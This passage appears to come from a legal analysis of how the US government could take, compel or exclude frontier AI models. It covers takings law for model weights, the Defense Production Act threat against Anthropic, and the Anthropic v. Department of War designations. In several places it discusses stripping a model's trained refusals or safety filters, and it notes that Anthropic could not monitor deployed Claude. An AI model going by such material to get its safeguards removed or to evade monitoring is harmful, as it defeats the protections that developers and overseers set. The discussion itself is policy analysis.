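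A developer that hands weights to an agency therefore needs an express promise that limits both use and disclosure. The need for such a promise could soon arise outside procurement. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to new models before release, under confidentiality protections. If officials received weights for testing and then used them in intelligence operations, the developer could compare its position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. The comparison would be weaker if the government had promised only to keep the weights secret, because running the model in secret would not break that promise.

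If the developer and the agency have a contract, courts usually expect the developer to sue for breach rather than for a taking. The Federal Circuit explained in *Hughes Communications Galaxy v. United States* (2001) that the government normally acts as a commercial party when it contracts, so the remedy comes from the contract. The Takings Clause matters most when the government takes weights it has no contract to hold.

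### Compensation instead of an injunction

The Supreme Court threw out the trial judge's order, even though some of Monsanto's data might have been taken. An owner cannot get an injunction against a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if it can sue for compensation afterward, and Monsanto could sue under the Tucker Act after arbitration. Monsanto also could not object that the main beneficiaries were rival companies. Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and increase competition, which the Court considered a public use, and national defense would easily qualify as one too.

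The U.S. Supreme Court kept the limit on injunctions in *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019). Rose Mary Knick owned land with a small graveyard, and her township ordered cemetery owners to open their cemeteries to the public during the day. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a government violates the Takings Clause as soon as it takes property without paying. He rejected a footnote in *Monsanto* suggesting that no taking occurs if the owner later receives full compensation. But he also wrote that as long as owners can obtain compensation afterward, "governments need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities."

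Roberts explained this limit historically. Early American courts ordered governments to give property back because owners usually had no way to claim its full value in money. State courts stopped granting such orders in the 1870s, once they began to allow suits for compensation. If Congress authorized the seizure of model weights but barred developers from claiming compensation, the early courts' reason for granting injunctions would apply again.

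*Knick* also endorsed an older rule that protects the government's contractors. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes for the government washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that the owner could not sue the company for carrying out work that Congress had validly authorized, because he could seek compensation from the United States. A contractor that ran lawfully seized weights could claim the same protection, even without section 1498.

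According to Musser, *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, is the only decision to strike down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their formulas, and had tried and failed to copy one another's. They objected to publication, but complied without suing when Texas required similar lists and kept trade secrets confidential.

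The court upheld an injunction against the Massachusetts law, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic harm and the nature of the state's action. He distinguished *Monsanto* because the tobacco companies had not yet handed over their secrets. According to Musser, the other judge thought publication was a taking simply because it would destroy the property completely. Holland & Knight (2004) reports that the dissenting judge accepted Torruella's three-part test but would have upheld the law.

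The tobacco companies' victory would not help a developer much against the Pentagon. Musser attributes the injunction to the lack of a way to compensate the companies, whereas the Tucker Act provides one for federal takings. Even against a state, a developer must show that a real secret is at risk. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data, because the developer xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed.

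### A seizure without a statute

Suppose the president orders the Pentagon to copy a developer's weights and promises to pay, but Congress has passed no law on the subject. A similar order led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Steelworkers had called a national strike for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could recover full compensation later.

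The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black doubted that owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, and thought the harm to a working business would be difficult to measure. He held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Truman's position as commander in chief did not give him that power, because taking property to keep factories running was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

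Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that only Congress can raise the money for compensation, so only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterward. Justice Robert Jackson emphasized that Congress had already set procedures for seizing industrial property. Truman had not followed them, and a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

The government had called one of those procedures, in the Defense Production Act, too "cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953. Another law Jackson mentioned, the Selective Service Act, still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a mandatory military order. The government might argue that a data center is such a plant, but it would be harder to argue that the statute lets officials copy a file and leave the plant with its owner. Congress could pass a clearer law.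 The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

The developer's remedy depends on whether the official had authority to seize the weights. If the official had none, sovereign immunity does not bar an injunction. The developer may also be unable to claim compensation, because the United States pays for a taking only if Congress directly or indirectly authorized it, and this gives a judge a further reason to order the weights returned. If a valid statute authorizes the seizure, the official is acting for the government, so the developer can claim compensation and the usual grounds for an injunction no longer apply.

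The line is less clear when an official has some authority but misuses it. In *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that an official can act within his authority even if he misapplies the law, which leaves the owner with a claim for compensation. A Pentagon official who misread a procurement statute could therefore argue that money was an adequate remedy. An official who had only a presidential order would be in much the same position as Sawyer.

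War might also change the answer. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the Supreme Court accepted that Army officers could press private steamboats into service during a Civil War emergency, provided the government paid for them. Douglas distinguished such seizures from Truman's seizure of the steel mills. If the Pentagon copied weights from a data center in Oregon for general military use, that would look more like Truman's seizure than an officer's decision during a campaign.

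Even a successful suit might come too late. The trial judge in *Youngstown* ruled three weeks after Truman seized the steel mills, and an appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled on June 2, nearly eight weeks after the seizure. The steel companies could then take back their mills, but in that time an agency could have copied a set of weights many times. A judge could order the agency to delete the copies, but the developer could not easily check a classified network for them.

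Existing law protects a developer better against disclosure than against misuse. Under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), a company can ask a district court to stop an agency from releasing information in violation of the Trade Secrets Act. A developer could do this if the Pentagon planned to give the developer's weights to a competitor without legal authority, but it would not work against an agency that kept the weights to itself and used them for surveillance.

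### The price of a copy

When a seizure is lawful, just compensation is normally the property's market value. Courts ignore what the property is worth to the government, as in the *Leesona* battery case, and exclude any price increase caused by the government's own need. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), for example, the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owner of a requisitioned tugboat for the value added by the government's wartime demand for tugs.

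The owner's personal reasons for refusing to sell do not count either. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court said that an owner must bear the loss of value that comes from an "idiosyncratic attachment" to property. A developer's belief that nobody should use its model for autonomous weapons would probably count as such an attachment. The Court did let the laundry claim for the value of its customer routes, because the Army had taken over the whole business. A developer would have a similar claim if the government took over its servers, but not if the government only copied its weights and left the developer free to serve its customers.

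*Monsanto* also rules out compensation for sales lost because disclosure reveals that a product is harmful. Blackmun explained that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's advantage over competitors, and those lost sales are not part of that value. By the same reasoning, a developer probably could not recover for subscribers who left after learning that the Pentagon had used its weights for surveillance.

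The amount of compensation would depend heavily on whether the weights stayed secret. Suppose a developer expects to sell access to a model for nine months before a successor replaces it. The developer makes a profit of $400 million a month, which would drop to $100 million if its rivals could run the same weights. Agencies pay $5 million a month for a license to run their own copy. The Pentagon values its use of the model at $1 billion.

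| Hypothetical seizure | Developer's loss | Compensation before interest |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon secretly runs a copy for six months, then deletes it | License fees of $5 million a month for six months | $30 million |
| The Pentagon publishes the weights on the first day | Profits of $300 million a month for nine months | $2.7 billion |

The Pentagon's $1 billion benefit affects neither figure. A court would probably reduce the second, because a buyer would allow for the chance of a competitor releasing a better model within the nine months. It might reduce the first if comparable models were available for less.

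The government could argue that it owes nothing for the temporary copy. Under *Monsanto*, a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, and the Pentagon does not sell AI models. O'Connor also thought the difference between an agency's internal use of a secret and public disclosure was important. But the developer would probably have the better argument. Blackmun called the right to exclude others central to a trade secret, and the Pentagon would have used the weights without paying a fee that other agencies pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes possession of personal property, in that case a share of farmers' raisins. Unlike the farmers, the developer keeps the original, which is a good reason to award a license fee rather than the full value of the model.

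If the developer won, the money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that Congress created in 1956 to pay judgments against the United States. Agencies must reimburse the fund when they lose an ordinary contract dispute, but not when they lose a takings case. A Pentagon office could therefore take the weights without paying the $30 million from its own budget, so the prospect of an award would do little to discourage it. If Congress instead told the Pentagon to acquire the weights through formal condemnation, by asking a court to transfer them and set the price, the Pentagon would generally need an appropriation to pay for them. The Judgment Fund does not resolve Douglas's objection in *Youngstown*, because setting money aside for judgments does not authorize officials to seize property.

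### Running the weights after a seizure

Weights are of little use without suitable chips, software that runs the model efficiently and engineers who understand how it behaves. The blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier AI company, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that this limits what the government can gain by force. jhallard calls access to an existing model "a depreciating asset", because better commercial models would be available within three months, and within a year the seized model might be worse than one that a skilled hobbyist could run at home.

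The essay then describes a hypothetical in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. A few senior researchers quit, the rest work less hard, and investors worry that the government will take more. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals. The scale of this decline is a guess. Meta is better evidence. It had hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, by jhallard's account in early 2026, still had not caught up. If a willing company could not assemble a successful team with that much money, a government would probably struggle to do it by compulsion.

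The argument works best if the Pentagon wants a steady supply of the newest models, because it then has a strong reason to bargain with the developer. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will move gradually toward reporting rules, security clearances and priority access while leaving the companies in private hands, partly because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation and the Constitution.

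But an agency may not need the newest model for a use the policy forbids. It could sort intercepted messages with the same weights for years, and jhallard accepts that the military often cares more about reliability than about the latest capabilities. Refusals trained into the model would not stop the agency for long either, because its engineers or a contractor could remove them cheaply.

Contractors could also run the model. Other AI developers are best able to do this, and several already supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But giving one of them the weights would expose the secret to a competitor and could move the compensation from the first row of the hypothetical toward the second. The Pentagon could limit this risk by hiring a company that does not compete with the developer, or by keeping the staff who run the model away from the contractor's commercial work. Adapting the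 model to different chips and software would still take time.

The government could also try to make the developer cooperate, by ordering it to supply the model or by influencing its management. In jhallard's scenario, the government bails out the struggling company in exchange for board seats and could then replace the chief executive. New managers could hand over software, documents and later versions of the model that a seizure of one set of weights would miss. They could not stop researchers from resigning, but that obstacle is likely to weaken as AI does more of the work of building AI. jhallard argues that a company that depends on 200 researchers is difficult to coerce, while one run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much more like an ordinary defense contractor.

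## Compelled supply: the threat to use the Defense Production Act

The government's powers over patents, copyrights and trade secrets let it use what a developer has already made, but they do not require the developer to keep its servers running or to change a model. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War, might impose such duties. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026, that he would invoke the Act if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

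### Priorities and allocations

Title I of the Act contains two main powers. The priorities power lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract ahead of its other work. Officials call such a contract a rated order. If an AI company's servers were full, a rated order would require it to serve the Pentagon before other customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the government regularly uses this power, including for software, and that the dispute with Anthropic was not about it.

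To secure that priority, the president may also "require acceptance and performance" of defense contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. A company may therefore have to take on a customer it would rather refuse. The statute exempts employment contracts.

The allocations power is broader and less familiar. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminum. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that officials have barely used it since.

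A 2012 executive order gives the commerce secretary these powers over most goods and services, presumably including AI. The Pentagon places its rated orders under Commerce Department regulations, so Hegseth would have needed that department's help, or a new order from the president, to issue an allocation.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In the statute, however, this condition applies to controlling a material's general distribution among civilians, so an order to one AI company for the Pentagon's own use probably would not trigger it.

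Anthropic would also have struggled to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. President Joe Biden had used Title VII of the Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. His order, since rescinded, only required them to share information, and Rozenshtein calls the move to Title I "an enormous escalation".

### Price, penalties and liability to other customers

Title I does not let the government set the price it pays. Congress let the original Act's price-setting and requisition powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act now bars price controls unless Congress approves them by joint resolution.

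Under section 707, the supplier also cannot charge more for a rated order than for "generally comparable orders", or impose different terms on it. A developer that sells access to a model for $5 per million words could not charge the Pentagon $500 for the same service to discourage surveillance. But if the developer has never sold permission for surveillance, there may be no comparable order, and the two sides would have to negotiate.

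Under the Commerce Department's regulation, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. The department can still direct the supplier to accept the order.

Willfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime. The Act sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but a general sentencing law raises the usual maximum fine for a company to $200,000. Even the larger fine is trivial for Anthropic, which Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) valued at $380 billion, but its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce the order, a remedy the developer can seldom obtain against the government.

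Section 707 also protects a company from damages for anything resulting "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million for late delivery of airliners because the trial court had applied this defense too narrowly to delays caused by Vietnam War military orders. An AI company that cut off commercial customers to serve the Pentagon could use the same defense. Those customers probably could not recover their losses from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company whose contract to buy steel became worthless when the government requisitioned the steel mill's output.

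The Act's liability shield makes it harder for a developer to say that its promises to others prevent it from complying, but it does not entitle the developer to reimbursement if someone sues anyway. During the Vietnam War, the government used the Act to order the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies. Veterans later sued the companies over harm to their health, and Hercules, one of the companies, paid nearly $19 million as its share of the settlement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government repay Hercules, because the Act provides immunity but not indemnity. A developer forced to supply a model for targeting would face a similar risk if the victims of a mistaken strike sued and it settled.

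### The Act in December 2026

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), postponed the expiry from September 30 to December 11. The president signed the law on September 2, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

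If the Act lapsed, the government would lose its Title I powers, but the liability shield would remain, since the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among the permanent provisions. Congress revived the Act after both of its earlier lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the government could still place mandatory orders under the Selective Service Act, although that statute is poorly suited to hosted access to a model.

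A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The limit would restrain the Pentagon only modestly, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

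Recent announcements under the Act have mostly concerned energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes federal money for pipelines, power lines and coal plants, offered as an incentive under Title III. Officials are also preparing to use compulsion in that industry. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that in December the Interior Department issued rules for placing rated energy orders, which companies must generally accept.

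### The same Claude without its contractual limits

Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth might have made under Title I. The Pentagon could have asked for the existing Claude without the contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, or it could have told Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused such work. He thinks the first was more likely.

The government would argue that removing the usage restrictions does not change the product, because the Pentagon would use the same weights with the same abilities under a different contract. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. If that makes the unrestricted version a new product, Anthropic can point out that the Act does not clearly authorize orders for products a supplier does not sell.

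The government has the stronger argument, because removing a contract clause takes no engineering. But the developer's position has some support, since software vendors routinely treat different permissions for the same program as separate products. In *Bitmanagement*, the judge put a higher price on simultaneous-use licenses than on licenses for individual users, although the code was the same.

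Anthropic would have had another defense to a rated order even if the product was the same. A supplier may reject a buyer who will not accept its regularly established terms of sale, and a usage policy that applies to customers in general looks like such a term. The government could respond that "terms of sale" covers only commercial matters such as price and delivery. It could add that Anthropic does not apply one policy to everyone, since in 2024 the company announced exceptions that let some agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Alternatively, the Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order.

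An allocation order would avoid the argument about terms of sale, because the statute lets the president allocate services on conditions he chooses. Rozenshtein thinks this language favors the government, though he cites Charlie Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

The developer's best answer is that allocation means dividing up something scarce. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve allocations for cases where rated orders cannot meet defense needs, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. The Pentagon could have had as much of Claude as it wanted for the permitted uses, but Anthropic had not agreed to the others. If "conditions" includes deleting a seller's terms, the government could use a power to ration materials such as copper to rewrite almost any commercial contract. This argument is probably stronger than Rozenshtein allows,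 at least until Commerce amends its regulations.

Even if the Pentagon won on the contract terms, it might not get a usable system. Claude could refuse a request because of its training, and a separate filter could block the answer. Switching off a filter falls between the two demands Rozenshtein describes. It changes how the service behaves without changing the weights, and a developer that already adjusts its filters for different customers would struggle to call the result a new product.

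### A retrained Claude without its refusals

A retrained model looks much more like a new product, but the Act's text gives the government some support. Its definition of "services" includes work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, which arguably covers retraining Claude. The Act also refers to anyone capable of performing a contract, not only those who already sell the item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the government can make a company accept orders for products it does not ordinarily make.

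The government could also cite Anthropic's conduct. In June 2025 the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. That would make it hard for Anthropic to claim that it never adjusts refusals for the government. Anthropic could reply that it made those adjustments for work it was willing to support, and that no customer has ever bought a version trained to assist with mass surveillance.

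Developers often train versions of their models that don't refuse requests for their own safety tests, so the Pentagon might order one of those instead. But the Commerce Department's regulation lets a supplier reject such an order if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Baker doubts that the Act covers products a company does not normally supply, and argues that if Congress wanted such a power, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine supports him. Courts applying it look for clear authorization from Congress before they accept that a law gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government would respond that the Defense Production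 Act is expressly about compelling companies to supply things, but that does not settle how far the compulsion extends.

The Act bars officials from using Title I to make a private person help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it. The government could infer that other weapons need no special approval, and that a company's objection to autonomous weapons is therefore irrelevant. A developer could answer that the clause sets out who in the executive branch is responsible for the decision and does not expand what Title I covers.

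The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders to fill procedural gaps. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order, concluding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The Pentagon would have a stronger case because the Defense Production Act gives the government power to compel companies. But the Apple case suggests that a judge may hesitate before ordering a company to build something to defeat its own product's safeguards.

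If the Pentagon had Anthropic's model weights, it could remove the model's refusals fairly inexpensively without relying on Anthropic's engineers. The Act gives it no obvious way to get the weights, because a developer that sells only hosted access does not supply them and the Act no longer includes the power to requisition property.

Even a valid order would be difficult to enforce, because disobeying it is a crime only if done willfully, and training is imprecise. If a retrained Claude still refused one surveillance request in twenty, a judge would have to decide whether Anthropic was defying the order or had trained the model badly.

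### Constitutional objections to forced retraining

Anthropic's first constitutional argument would be that forced retraining compels speech. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company can be exercising free speech when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Several justices doubted how far this protection extends to automated systems, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a company left the decisions to an AI tool. Anthropic could distinguish its case by pointing to the principles it writes and publishes for Claude, which are plainly speech and which it trains the model to follow.

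The government could rely on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had objected to a statute that withheld federal funds from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court held that the statute regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. A model that sorts phone records on a classified network has even less of a public audience than the recruiters had. The government would say that it wants a working tool and does not care what the tool expresses.

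The comparison with the law schools is weaker for retraining than for dropping contract terms, because the schools only had to let recruiters in, while retraining would require Anthropic to create something. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that a state could not make a web designer produce wedding websites with a message she opposed. But the parties agreed that the websites were expressive, and a ranked list of targets is much harder to describe that way. The speech claim would therefore probably be weakest for the military uses Anthropic most objects to. It would be stronger against an order to change Claude's answers to moral questions in general.

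Engineers might object that the order forces them to work, in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court interpreted "involuntary servitude" in a criminal statute to mean labor compelled by physical or legal coercion. An order under the Act would bind the company, and because of the exception for employment contracts, the government cannot use Title I to make an individual keep working. An engineer who objected could resign, so the objection would probably fail in court. Resignations could still limit the power in practice, since a company whose specialists have left may no longer be "capable" of the work.

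The third objection is that the government would be taking Anthropic's property. Anthropic would have to use its weights, computers and staff time for a customer it had turned away, and it might lose other customers as a result. The government replies that it would pay for the service. If the price was too low, Anthropic could sue for more in the Court of Federal Claims, and under *Knick* the option to bring that claim would normally rule out an injunction. The takings argument might therefore increase the payment, but it would not prevent the retraining.

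### Challenging an order

Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The developer would have a better chance of getting an injunction here than in a suit over a broken usage limit. It would claim that the order exceeded the Act or violated the First Amendment. Because those rights would not come from a contract, the government could not easily send the case to the Court of Federal Claims. The steel companies won their mills back in *Youngstown* on a similar claim about the limits of presidential power.

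Complying during the lawsuit would do less lasting damage if the Pentagon used the model on Anthropic's servers than if it seized the weights. If Anthropic won, it could withdraw the retrained model, although it could not undo any surveillance the Pentagon had already carried out.

No court has ruled on these questions, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat. The Pentagon instead moved to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that national defense required its model. Baker observes that the mere existence of such a power can be enough to bring a company to an agreement, much as the threat to buy generic Cipro may have helped lower Bayer's price. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions. A developer that depended more on federal business might have given in, and the Act's legal limits would be just as uncertain.

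## Exclusion of the supplier: Anthropic v. Department of War

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supplier rather than compelling it to provide an unrestricted Claude. In March 2026 it issued two supply chain risk designations, formal findings that let an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts on security grounds. A federal judge in California set one aside in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

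### The agreement and the two prohibitions

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

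Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". After Anthropic delivered a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Claude Gov models recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitoring could not block an answer. If the Pentagon had ignored the policy, Anthropic would have learned of it only from someone else.

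In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and might, when used for surveillance, collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

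Anthropic also offered to allow exceptions, which may have hurt its position. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled that at a meeting on December 4 the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He later accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But a commander who has to call a supplier for permission during an attack could reasonably conclude that the supplier has a veto.

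On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued the memo that made "any lawful use" the standard term for any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The requirement appears under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then, Anthropic had been negotiating over one deployment.

Relations worsened over a military operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something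 else. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

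At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order, in which he announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

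The formal paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Hegseth signed the determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products.

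### Claude during the phase-out

The Pentagon therefore planned to keep using Claude for months after declaring it a security risk. Whether it kept to Anthropic's terms depends partly on which terms still applied. The two sides never completed a new contract. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would "never outweigh" the safety of American troops, but he did not announce that the old terms had ended. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary and docket of the Washington case, the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic. The companies that carried Claude on their platforms had also agreed to the usage policy, and they probably remained bound by it as long as they supplied the model. Anthropic might therefore have had a claim against a platform company but not against the agency that used Claude.

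The Pentagon's public account of its AI use in the war with Iran is consistent with the ban on autonomous warfare. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans make the final decisions. If a person approved any targets that Claude proposed, the Pentagon would have stayed within the limit. Michael also seems to have treated the terms as a relevant standard, since he complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had questioned a use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service".

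There is less evidence about surveillance. Lin cites news reports from around April that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Because the NSA intercepts communications, a ban on mass surveillance matters more there than almost anywhere else in government, but it is unclear what terms applied. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke either prohibition, but this is only weak evidence that it complied, because the Pentagon and its contractors held the prompts and Anthropic could not read even the risk scores.

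### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes that give similar powers in different words. In 2010, Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader and also lets the heads of other agencies exclude suppliers. Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

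| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
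| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside on August 27 | Designation upheld on September 25 |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to designations under the 2018 Act. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge the designation made under it in a district court, using the Administrative Procedure Act, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. It filed both cases on March 9. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) stresses that the two designations rest on different legal authority.

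Anthropic did not ask either court to enforce its usage policy. It alleged that officials had exceeded their powers and punished it for its speech, so it did not have to bring a contract claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

### The ruling in California

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she summarized Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeals court in California agreed to wait for the ruling in Washington. Parloff, who covered a later hearing for the legal publication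 Lawfare, notes that both sides wanted Lin to decide the case on the written record.

She did so on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favor. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to deployed models. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic.

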